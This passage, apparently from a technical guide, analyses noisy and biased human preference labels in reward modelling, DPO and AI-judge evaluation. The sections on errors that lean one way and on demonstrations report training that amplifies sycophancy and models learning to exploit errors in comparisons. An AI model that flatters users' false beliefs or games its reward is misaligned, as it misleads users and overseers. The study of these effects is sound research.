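Developers also need more labels. For outputs of similar quality, the number needed to find the better one grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many labels at 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

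A developer who knows the flip rate can undo the shrinkage on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × L(recorded label) − e × L(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e)

L is the usual penalty for failing to fit a label. When e is 0.2, the corrected penalty for each comparison is 1.33 times the penalty for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the penalty for the opposite label. Averaged over random flips, this equals the penalty that clean labels would have given. However, each label has more influence on the model, so the model's results vary more from one dataset to the next.

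Nobody knows the flip rate. The guide gives 5–20% as the range for most real data, but estimates for Anthropic's public dataset alone vary more than that. Wu infers 10–15% from the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, although that agreement would imply about 25% if both groups erred independently and equally often. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues had eight reward models score the same dataset. On 26% of pairs, most of the models disagreed with the human label. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise at 39%. None of these methods can separate mistakes from differences of taste. The choice of estimate matters because correcting for 10% flips multiplies the observed lead over one half by 1.25, while correcting for 39% multiplies it by about 4.5.

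A single flip rate for all prompts is also unrealistic. *Optimal Transport* argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce noisier labels. *CleanRM* (2026) makes the same point and proposes correcting the labels using a few clean ones. This method suits prompts with a right answer better than matters of taste, where it is unclear who could supply a clean label.

Reward models stay fairly accurate despite random errors in their training labels, even without any correction for those errors. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced half of their training labels with random ones, average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. About half of the random labels would still be right, so replacing half the labels is closer to flipping 25% of them than 50%. With entirely random labels, accuracy was 53.2%, barely better than guessing.

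### Errors that lean one way

Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 points, but B is longer, and raters treat the extra length as worth 0.8 points. They will then pick A only 43% of the time. Random flips could never push A below 50%. Collecting thousands more comparisons doesn't help, because it only measures the 43% more precisely. A majority vote among three raters with the same bias makes things slightly worse, because B wins a three-rater vote more often than a single comparison.

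The reward model learns from these labels that length is worth points, and the last stage of training amplifies the error. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting model gives each output a new probability proportional to

old probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the output's score and β is the strength of the penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this framework to study sycophancy, which it defines as endorsing a user's false belief. Raters do seem to lean this way. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an earlier analysis of human preference data found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views.

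For example, suppose 20% of the starting model's answers endorse a user's false belief, and the reward model scores those answers 0.5 points higher than the others. A gap of 0.5 means raters pick the endorsement 62% of the time, which is a mild bias. With β at 1, training raises the share of endorsements from 20% to 29%. With β at 0.25 the share reaches 65%, and with β at 0.1 it reaches 97%.

Sycophancy grows at first if the starting model's answers that endorse the belief tend to score higher than its other answers, as they do in the example. In other words, endorsement and score must have a positive covariance. If endorsements were also badly written and scored lower on average, a little training would reduce them despite the raters' bias.

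Confidence may work in the same way as length and flattery. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed factual errors in assertive answers, and found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes outputs disproportionately more assertive. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a simple case in which such training lowers the share of acceptable outputs, even though the reward model predicted acceptability well on its training data. This can happen when a feature that correlated with quality in the training data no longer does in use.

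### Deliberately corrupted labels

To measure the effect of flips directly, Wu swapped the winner and loser in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the resulting data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested both on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

The reward margin is the average amount by which the output that people chose outscores the one they rejected. It halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the small model and 32.6% for the large one. The flip formula predicts halving at 25% for close pairs and at lower rates for pairs with a wide gap. The large model's figure is above that 25% maximum, but it comes from a fitted curve, and Wu tested no rates between 30% and 50%.

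Accuracy changed much less. The small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%, which left it at chance. A developer would probably not investigate a drop of 0.9 points.

Accuracy can miss the damage for several reasons. It counts only which output scores higher, and random flips shrink gaps without reversing them. The test labels contain errors too. If a quarter of them are wrong, every change in true accuracy shows up at half its size, so the fall of 4.5 points would really be 9. Changes can also cancel out. With 10% flips, the small model made a different choice from the clean one on 11.3% of test pairs. To produce a net loss of 0.9 points, about 6.1% must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. (Two clean models trained from different random starting points would also differ on some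 pairs.)

Smaller gaps between scores harm training only when they become so small that ordinary errors in the scores reverse them. If every gap halved, the outputs would stay in the same order, and halving β would restore the original effect on training.

Wu looked for this harm by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and using each reward model to select the best. Wu measured quality with another score, from the reward model trained on unaltered labels. Selecting with the model trained on unaltered labels improved this score by 0.335, and the improvement shrank towards zero as the flip rate approached 50%. The measure favours that model because it comes from the same training labels. The improvement was bound to reach zero at 50%, since labels flipped at that rate contain no information about which output is better.

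Wu also warns that every corrupted reward model gave its chosen answers higher scores as it chose from more answers, which could look like progress. The same happens with any scores, even random ones, because the highest of 64 numbers can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A reward model's own scores are therefore no evidence that its selections are improving.

In another test, Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest margins or those with the largest. Flipping the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal and changed the small model's choices on 40% of test pairs. Flipping the largest-margin pairs left the signal mostly intact and changed the model's choices on 23%. Wu concludes that errors on close pairs are especially harmful because those pairs contribute most to learning.

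That result is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model. Labels on nearly equal outputs are already close to random, so reversing them should do little harm, while reversing a clear preference trains the reward model to make a serious error. The pattern appeared with both kinds of reward model, so it is probably not an accident of one training run, but it needs an explanation before developers rely on it.

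Random flips also made the scores depend more on answer length. The correlation between the two rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. As labels become less informative, a reward model seems to rely more on simple features of the text, so random label errors can produce systematic errors in the scores.

### Correcting demonstrations instead of training on comparisons

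Developers usually train a language model on demonstrations, which are example answers written by people, before training it on comparisons. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied what happens when both are unreliable. They used small language models to produce flawed demonstrations and comparisons for training larger models. The tasks were school mathematics problems, database code and instructions that included unsafe requests.

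Training on the flawed demonstrations worked fairly well, and the larger models became more accurate than the small models that had produced the demonstrations. DPO on the flawed comparisons then improved the models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. On the mathematics problems, DPO helped when the researchers replaced the flawed comparisons with correct ones.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict in how strongly to penalize the model for straying from its starting point. A weak penalty let the model learn to exploit errors in the comparisons, but a strong one kept it from changing enough to unlearn the mistakes in its demonstrations. When the comparisons were correct, training could use a weak penalty, and the model improved greatly.

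Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to repair the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train one model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the rater to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lose, up to a limit of 15% per round.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised set.

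Suppose half of the demonstrations and half of the new answers are correct, independently of each other. In a quarter of the comparisons, the new answer is correct and the demonstration is wrong, and in another quarter the reverse is true. Per 100 prompts, a rater who is right 60% of the time accepts 15 improvements and 10 bad replacements, which raises the share of correct demonstrations from 50% to 55%. A wrong comparison leaves one bad example in the data, but the model isn't trained against a score it could exploit.

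Refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. Replacing demonstrations without using the comparisons made the models worse, so the comparisons were necessary. Part of refinement's advantage may come from favoring the comparisons on which the rater was most confident. The number of replacements was limited, and when more demonstrations lost than the limit allowed, the researchers replaced those with the most confident ratings.

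Ye and colleagues repeated the test with people under time pressure, who had one to two minutes to write an answer and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two. One person, asked to explain a random forest (a machine learning method), described an unmapped forest, and a rater replaced this answer with a model's correct explanation. Refinement again did better, while DPO with a weak penalty improved quickly and then levelled off. The pattern looked most like the simulations with flawed demonstrations and correct comparisons, which suggests that people compared the answers fairly well even in a hurry. The study tested only DPO, so it is unclear whether training with a separate reward model would fail in the same way.

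### Contested pairs in reward models

Flipped labels are errors, but raters also disagree because they want different things. When they do, a reward model should give the two outputs similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether one does on HelpSteer2, using a model trained to predict the average helpfulness scores that people gave.

| Type of pair | Average gap between predicted scores |
|---|---|
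| Raters agree on a winner | 1.57 |
| Raters strongly prefer opposite outputs | 1.34 |
| All contested pairs | 1.22 |
| Most raters call a tie | 0.86 |

The gap between the reward model's two scores was almost as large for strongly contested pairs as for agreed ones. Random errors alone produce some gap, so ties are a better baseline than zero. For contested pairs as a whole, the gap was about halfway between the gaps for ties and agreed pairs.

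The common practice of reducing several raters' votes to a majority label is part of the reason reward models fail to distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. A vote of three to one and a vote of four to zero both become "A is better". Training on every individual vote made reward models less decisive overall, but they still failed to make this distinction.

A single score per output cannot show how much people disagree about it, so Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict both an average score and a variance. They treat the difference between two outputs' scores as normally distributed, and count a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie and one beyond 1.5 in either direction as a strong preference. If two outputs have the same average and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the predicted chance of a tie is 90%. If the standard deviation is 2, the chance of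 a tie is 20% and the chance of a strong preference is 45%. An ordinary reward model would predict a score difference of zero in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods by how often each ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed pair. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
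|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Average and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Predicting a variance improved detection without reducing accuracy, but a detection rate of about 0.6 is still poor. A developer who used the predicted variance to set aside contested pairs would also set aside many pairs that raters agreed on, so it is more useful for choosing which pairs people should look at again.

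### Dropping and relabeling pairs

Many developers remove doubtful pairs. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mix of agreement levels, and a random selection. The mixed set produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set produced by far the least accurate.

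They also checked how well each reward model's scores matched expert ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

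Only the poor result for the lowest-agreement pairs is clear. Keeping only high-agreement pairs also seems to preserve qualities that are easy to see and lose subtler ones such as coherence and relevance, but this is less certain because large differences can apparently arise without much difference in agreement. The correlation for factual consistency was 0.69 for the random selection and 0.35 for the spread, even though the two had nearly the same mix of agreement levels.

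There is also a theoretical reason to keep close pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, the information one label gives about the gap between two outputs' scores is proportional to P(1 − P), so a label on an evenly matched pair gives about 5.5 times as much information as one on a pair with a gap of 3. Labels on close pairs therefore help estimate how the two scores should relate, even though each label is a poor guide to which output is better.

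Dropping slight preferences also distorts the size of the gap. In the earlier worked example with a gap of 1, raters called A much better 26.9% of the time and B much better 4.7% of the time. If a developer keeps only these strong preferences, A wins 85% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.74. The filter therefore makes the reward model overestimate the gap, whereas random flips make it underestimate the gap.

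Removing raters also changes the data. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded raters they classed as inconsistent, mean harm ratings shifted by over 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Yeh and colleagues relabeled pairs instead of only dropping them. All eight reward models in their committee disagreed with the human label on 7.1% of Anthropic's pairs. In one of these pairs, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the crowdworker chose the reply "Why don't you start by talking with your dog" over one that suggested a bed and toys. To find out why the labels and the committee disagreed, three people judged 160 pairs, 40 from each level of committee agreement, and explained their answers.

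Based on these explanations, Yeh and colleagues flipped the labels that all eight models rejected. They removed the harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agreed with the label, since both outputs were often bad. They kept the other pairs, including those where the split seemed to reflect taste. With GPT-4o as the judge, a language model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77% of 100 prompts. This rate was higher than for ten other cleaning methods, but its 95% confidence interval is about 68–84%, and counting ties overstates the advantage.

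Other evidence for the method is weaker. Accuracy rose from 72% for a model trained and tested on the original data to 83% for one trained and tested on the cleaned data, but the two figures aren't comparable because cleaning makes test labels easier to predict. The argument for flipping labels relies on a finding that 64% of the committee's unanimous rejections were human mistakes, but this counts only the pairs on which the three people also opposed the original label.

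More seriously, the models in a committee can share a bias. If all eight reward models favour long answers, they will mark a rater's considered preference for a short one as a mistake, and flipping that label removes evidence against their bias. Yeh and colleagues name the public dataset UltraFeedback as typical training data for such models. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback had a scoring bug, found months after its release, and that fixing it changed the preferred output in nearly half of all examples. Several models trained on the same faulty labels could agree and still be wrong. Asking people to compare the disputed pairs again would cost more, but it would prevent the committee from overriding human judgments.

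### Weighting comparisons

A developer can also keep doubtful pairs but let them affect the reward model less, or in a different way. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, sort comparisons by strength within a group, such as all those by one rater, and train the reward model to give stronger preferences wider gaps. For two comparisons with gaps s₁ and s₂, of which the first is stronger, training maximises

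exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1] × exp(s₂) / [exp(s₂) + 1]

The ones in the formula represent an imaginary comparison with no gap, which is always ranked last and keeps winners ahead of losers. With a single real comparison, the formula is Bradley–Terry. The method uses only the order of strengths, so raters don't have to mean the same thing by "much better".

Kaufmann and colleagues tried several measures of preference strength on MultiPref. Using agreement among the four raters improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 points. Using the raters' own ratings of strength improved it by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41), and using response time did not help. The reward model that used agreement needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary one, but every pair needs four labels, so the method doesn't save labels. It also discards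 ties, which are among the best evidence that a gap is small.

Khorasani and colleagues combine the stated strength of a preference with an estimate of how noisy each prompt is. In their version of DPO, a strong preference requires the preferred output to lead by a larger margin. The training program divides any shortfall by a scale between 0.5 and 2, so a higher scale softens the penalty. Since most prompts have only one pair, a small network predicts the scale from features of the prompt.

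The best version, which learns the scale and adjusts for length, beat ordinary DPO on 65.3% of 800 prompts, compared with 56.6% when the scale was fixed at 1. Without the length adjustment, learning the scale made little difference (55.8% against 54.8%). Each method was trained once, and a reward model judged the outputs. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the scale may reflect difficult prompts or errors by the models used to fit it, so the gain does not show that the scale measures raters' uncertainty.

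Another approach gives each rater a reliability parameter, which multiplies the quality gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater with a parameter of 0 guesses, and one with a high parameter rarely makes mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that one number per rater is too coarse, because the same person may judge cooking questions well and programming questions badly. The approach also treats every error as random, so a rater who consistently picks the longer output appears highly reliable.

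*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* instead proposes modeling what raters know. If raters can't check facts, their choices will depend too little on accuracy, and a model of their knowledge can correct for this. Suppose accuracy should have a weight of 2, but raters notice only a fifth of the differences in accuracy, so their choices imply a weight of 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by 0.2 recovers the correct weight. In the paper's test, the adjusted method gave factuality more weight than existing methods did.

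This is the only one of these remedies aimed at errors that lean one way, but it depends on an assumption that can't be checked from comparisons alone. A low weight on accuracy could mean that raters missed the errors or that they didn't mind them. If raters actually notice two fifths of the differences, the right weight is 1 and the correction gives 2. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* addresses a more general form of this problem. It interprets feedback using a model of what the rater believed the AI had done, and works out when more than one set of values still fits the data. Planting known errors in some outputs would show how often raters notice them.

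### Whether noise matters most late in training

As a language model improves, its outputs become more alike in quality and raters agree less about them. If the raters' errors are random flips, learning which output is better therefore takes more comparisons late in training, but each mistake does no more harm than it did earlier.

With no flipped labels, it takes roughly 60 labels to establish with 95% confidence that A is better when the gap is 0.5, and about 3 when the gap is 2. With 20% of labels flipped, it takes about 174 labels for the smaller gap and 15 for the larger. Close pairs therefore need many more labels in both cases, although flips increase the number by a smaller factor for the 0.5 gap (2.9) than for the 2 gap (5.2).

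However, choosing the worse of two similar outputs does little harm. If a developer follows one label per pair, random flips add an average loss of e × (2P − 1) × gap, where e is the share of labels flipped and P is the chance that an unflipped label favors the better output. With 20% of labels flipped, the added loss is 0.02 points when the gap is 0.5 and 0.30 points when the gap is 2. By this measure, random noise does more harm early in training, when one output may be far worse than the other.

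A bias that raters share can reverse a comparison when two outputs are close in quality. If a preference for length adds 0.8 points to the longer output, a shorter output that is 2 points better still wins, but one that is only 0.5 points better loses. Once most outputs are good and the gaps between them are small, writing more may be the easiest way for a model to raise its score.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why errors among the best outputs matter most. Suppose β is 0.5 and the starting model produces two outputs equally often. If their true scores are 3 and 0, and the reward model mistakenly gives the worse one an extra point, the trained model still produces it less than 2% of the time. If their true scores are 3 and 2.5, the same mistake leads the trained model to produce the worse one 73% of the time. In the paper's experiments, reward models that were wrong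 about the best outputs gave acceptable results at first, but results collapsed as the language model moved further from its starting point. *CARE* (2026) adds that the best outputs change during training, so a reward model that was accurate at the start has to be corrected along the way.

These results concern errors in the scores from any source. There is less evidence on human raters, but it agrees with them. In the study by Ye and colleagues, DPO on hurried human comparisons levelled off after early gains, and the simulated walkers that Metcalf and colleagues trained fell behind only in the last round of human feedback. Neither study varied the noise separately at each stage. Researchers could do that by adding the same share of random flips, or the same bias towards length, to early comparisons in one training run and to late comparisons in another.

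## What unreliable comparisons do to evaluation, and how many raters are needed

A developer can find out which of two systems is better even when individual comparisons are unreliable. If raters prefer the new system's output 55% of the time, one comparison is very weak evidence, but 550 wins in 1,000 comparisons are strong evidence that the new system is better. Collecting more comparisons reduces the effect of raters' random errors, but not of errors that favour one system.

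Han and Kim (2026) found examples of both in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They took 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where users compare answers from two unnamed systems. They had five AI judges compare the same answers. The votes covered nine systems, which form 36 possible pairs, and established a clear winner for 23 of them.

| AI judge | Kappa with single human votes | Pairs ranked differently from voters | Clear winners matching the voters' |
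|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 of 36 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 of 36 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 of 36 | 7 of 14 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku often disagreed with individual votes but ranked the systems almost exactly as the voters did. Other judges' errors favoured particular systems. For example, voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two judges from the same company, placed it fourth. Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's systems, but Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results. This comparison measures how well each judge matches Arena's users, who may overlook mistakes.

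A ranking can also be right when the formula behind it is slightly wrong. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. They attribute this to people judging near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting the formula hardly changed the leaderboard's order.

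### Sample sizes for a win rate

For two evenly matched systems, the win rate measured from n independent comparisons has a 95% margin of error of about 0.98/√n. Telling 52% from 50% requires a margin of at most 0.02, and therefore at least (0.98/0.02)² ≈ 2,400 comparisons.

Even 2,400 comparisons give only about a 50% chance of detecting a true win rate of 52%, because the measured rate will fall below 52% about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many comparisons.

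| True win rate | Comparisons for a margin equal to the lead | Comparisons for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 384 | 780 |
| 60% | 96 | 194 |
| 70% | 24 | 47 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of comparisons. With 20% of votes flipped at random, the 2,400 comparisons become almost 6,700.

A 52% win rate corresponds to a quality gap of only 0.08, which few users would notice. If a developer only cares about leads of 10 points or more, a few hundred comparisons are enough. Han and Kim's data included 23 pairs of systems in which one system had a win rate of at least 60%. For 15 of these pairs, random samples of 25 human votes pointed to the right winner at least 95% of the time. Seven pairs needed 50 votes and one needed 100.

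### When comparisons are not independent

These sample sizes assume that each comparison is independent of the others. Two people judging the same pair of outputs tend to vote the same way. When two systems are evenly matched overall, the correlation between their votes equals kappa, which is about 0.45 for raters who agree as often as InstructGPT's did.

If each pair of outputs gets m votes and the correlation between them is ρ, then n votes are worth only this many independent ones:

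effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| How 2,400 votes are spread | Effective number at ρ = 0.45 |
|---|---|
| 2,400 prompts, one vote each | 2,400 |
| 800 prompts, three votes each | 1,260 |
| 80 prompts, 30 votes each | 171 |

With only 80 prompts, even an unlimited number of votes would give no more information than 178 independent votes (80/0.45). One system may happen to do better on those 80 prompts, and more votes on them can't show how it would do on others. A second opinion on the same pair also adds less to the ranking when raters agree more reliably. A developer who wants to rank systems should therefore usually spend the budget on more prompts instead of more raters per prompt.

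Having few raters causes a similar problem, because one person may like a particular system's style on every prompt. If ten people each judge 240 different prompts, and two votes by the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, the 2,400 votes give about as much information as 185 independent ones. Hiring more people helps if their tastes differ, but it doesn't remove a bias that nearly everyone shares, and this calculation can't detect one.

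### Raters per item

Some uses of comparisons, such as benchmarks for reward models, require a trustworthy label for every pair of outputs, so several people have to judge each pair.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items, as opposed to differences between raters and random error. Averaging the scores of k raters leaves the differences between items unchanged and divides the rest of the variation by k. If one rater's reliability is R, the reliability of the average is:

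R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910. If one rater has a reliability of 0.3, using three raters gives 0.9/1.6 = 0.56, and using nine gives 2.7/3.4 = 0.79. Reaching 0.9 would take 21 raters.

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured single-rater reliability for text and speech. They took 100 prompts from the PRISM dataset, each with two responses, and turned the responses into speech. About half of the 94 participants read the responses and the rest listened to them. Each person scored the responses to 20 prompts on a slider from 1 to 100, which gave about nine scores per response in each format.

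A single reader's scores had a reliability of 0.241 and a single listener's had 0.312, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.094). The table applies the Spearman–Brown formula to both.

| Raters | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Reliability is commonly called moderate from 0.5 and good from 0.75. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that moderate reliability takes three to four raters, and that nine raters reach good reliability for audio and come close for text. They calculated their estimates for larger groups from the same statistical relationship, so the estimates do not independently confirm that reliability grows this way. Listeners averaged 136 seconds per prompt and readers 79, so nine listeners spend about 20 minutes in total on one prompt.

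High reliability doesn't rule out a shared bias. Longer responses got higher scores in both formats, especially in text. If raters reward length for its own sake, the formula counts the resulting score differences as real differences between items, and reliability goes up.

The format affected which response won. Readers' and listeners' average scores favoured the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts. If both groups had the same underlying preferences and scores followed a bell curve, reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.81 would imply about 78% agreement. But part of that reliability comes from some prompts having two good responses and others two bad ones, which doesn't help to pick a winner. Noise may therefore explain some of the gap between 53% and 78%.

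When raters only pick the better of two outputs, a majority vote takes the place of an average. If each of three raters independently has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90%. If each has a 55% chance, the majority is right only 57% of the time. With nine such raters, the majority would be right 62% of the time, and reaching 90% would take more than 160 raters. A small panel therefore helps most on pairs that a single rater would usually get right.

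Broukhim and colleagues suggest using AI scores to decide how many raters each prompt needs. When GPT-4o scored two responses far apart, one person's scores favoured the same response as the whole panel's on 76–78% of prompts. When it scored them close together, the figure was 49–52%. The researchers propose two raters for prompts with a wide gap and three for the others. Using fewer raters where the gap is wide makes sense, but a third rater will settle few of the close prompts. Recording those as ties may be more honest than forcing a label.

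### Scoring AI judges against human labels

Benchmarks for reward models and AI judges usually measure how often the model picks the same output as a person, and the accuracy ceiling limits this score. When two raters agree 70% of the time, the ceiling is between 70% and 82%, so a judge that scores 75% may be close to the best possible score or well below it.

An AI judge that avoids people's random errors can agree with a typical rater more often than a second rater would. That doesn't necessarily mean it judges quality better than people do, since it may also have learned their biases. Arena reports that its reward model, trained on millions of votes, predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading AI judges. A model trained on those votes would learn the voters' tastes, whether or not they reflect quality.

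A score above the upper limit, such as 85% when raters agree 70% of the time, would be suspicious. The judge may have been trained on the labels, the raters may have used a similar model to choose their answers, or the benchmark's makers may have removed the difficult pairs before testing the judge.

Measured agreement also depends on whether each label comes from one person or several. If 80% of people prefer the same output in each pair, two people agree 68% of the time, but one person matches the majority of three others 74% of the time. An AI judge that matches these majority labels 74% of the time is therefore no better than one more rater, even though its score is higher than the 68% agreement between two people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found this effect in real data, where using the majority label of three people instead of their individual labels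 raised the measured agreement of AI models with people by 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha.

In two recent studies, AI judges agreed with individual people slightly more than people agreed with each other. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, kappa was 0.63 between judge and human and 0.56 between humans. In *Auto-Features* (2026), where annotators linked phrases in car adverts to a list of features, the figures were 0.682 and 0.641. Both studies conclude only that the AI is about as reliable as one more annotator.

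Even that conclusion has weaknesses. The annotators for *MSI-Bench* saw the AI judge's written evidence before giving their verdicts, which may have drawn them towards its view. In *Auto-Features*, two people labeled only 108 items in common, while the AI labeled all 1,301, so the two kappas may reflect items of different difficulty.

A high overall score can also hide failure on the items that matter most. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested how well AI models find faulty items in a grammar benchmark. A panel of AI judges matched the human majority on 94.9% of items, compared with 93.4% for panels of five people. But the AI panel caught only 11% of the faulty items, while the human panels caught 44%. Since only 5.5% of the items were faulty, a judge that approved every item would have scored 94.5%.

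Agreement among several AI judges is weaker evidence than it seems. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena's staff in which twelve models judged the same answers. When all twelve picked the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. In Han and Kim's own data, three judges from different companies all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of comparisons. If their disagreements with the voter had been independent, this would have happened on only 3.5%.

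When all three judges oppose the voter, the judges may share a bias, or the voter may have made an unusual choice that every judge would oppose. Voter noise alone could make this happen more often than the judges' separate disagreement rates predict. Suppose each judge independently picks the more popular answer 85% of the time and the voter picks it 75% of the time. All three judges would then oppose the voter on about 16% of comparisons, while multiplying their separate disagreement rates would predict 3.4%. Telling these explanations apart would take several human votes on each pair.

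### Testing whether an AI judge can replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test for this decision. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets aside each person's labels in turn and checks, item by item, whether that person's label or the AI's is closer to the other people's labels. A paired t-test shows whether the AI does well enough against that person. The AI passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests.

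The test gives the AI an allowance for being cheaper than a person. With an allowance of 0.1, an AI can win even if the person does slightly better, as long as the AI is clearly less than 10 percentage points behind. Calderon and colleagues tested six AI models and four ways of prompting on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of the datasets. Because they tried so many combinations, this shows that a suitable judge often exists, but a judge picked without testing could still fail.

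Crowdsourced data often don't fit this design, because different people label different items and no three of them have enough items in common. *AltRA-Test* (2026) doesn't need shared annotators. It resamples labels to compare agreement within a group of people with agreement within a mixed group of people and the AI. The AI passes if the mixed group's agreement is not meaningfully lower.

*AltRA-Test* warns that a pass means little when annotators barely agree with one another. If they labelled at random, an AI that also labelled at random would agree with them as much as they agree with one another. The test cannot detect errors that the AI shares with annotators. Its standard form checks only whether the AI preserves what annotators have in common, so it can miss the loss of a minority's view.

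When most items have no human label, a developer can use a small human sample to correct the AI judge's bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends prediction-powered inference for this. Suppose an AI judge picks system A in 58% of 1,000 comparisons. In a random sample of 100 of these, people pick A 51 times and the AI judge picks it 57 times. The simplest correction subtracts this 6-point difference from 58%, which gives an estimated win rate of 52%.

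How much human work this saves depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with people's. At a correlation of 0.45, about the same as between two InstructGPT raters, the best-weighted version of the correction makes 100 human labels as informative as about 122 used alone. At a correlation of 0.8, they would be as informative as about 236. Han and Kim cite a proof that such corrections can save at most half of the human labels when the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates.

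*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends making the correction even when agreement looks high, and collecting at least 30 human labels per condition. Thirty labels are enough for the statistics to work but too few to detect small differences. On their own, 30 human comparisons have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### Steady judges and valid judges

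AI judges often repeat their own verdicts more reliably than people do, but this varies by model. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models judge conversations from MT-bench, a test with 80 questions, three times each. The most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of cases. Han and Kim's newer judges did so on 81% to 100% of cases. A person who repeats 68% of two-way choices, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, would make the same choice three times in a row about 52% of the time. The tasks differed and some allowed ties, so the comparison is rough.

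Turning off the random sampling of an AI judge's words can make its verdicts more consistent without making them more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier did this on a test of factual consistency in summaries, accuracy fell slightly for all three models. Taking the majority verdict from three runs with sampling on raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Repeated runs can average out a model's random errors, but they don't correct mistakes it makes every time.

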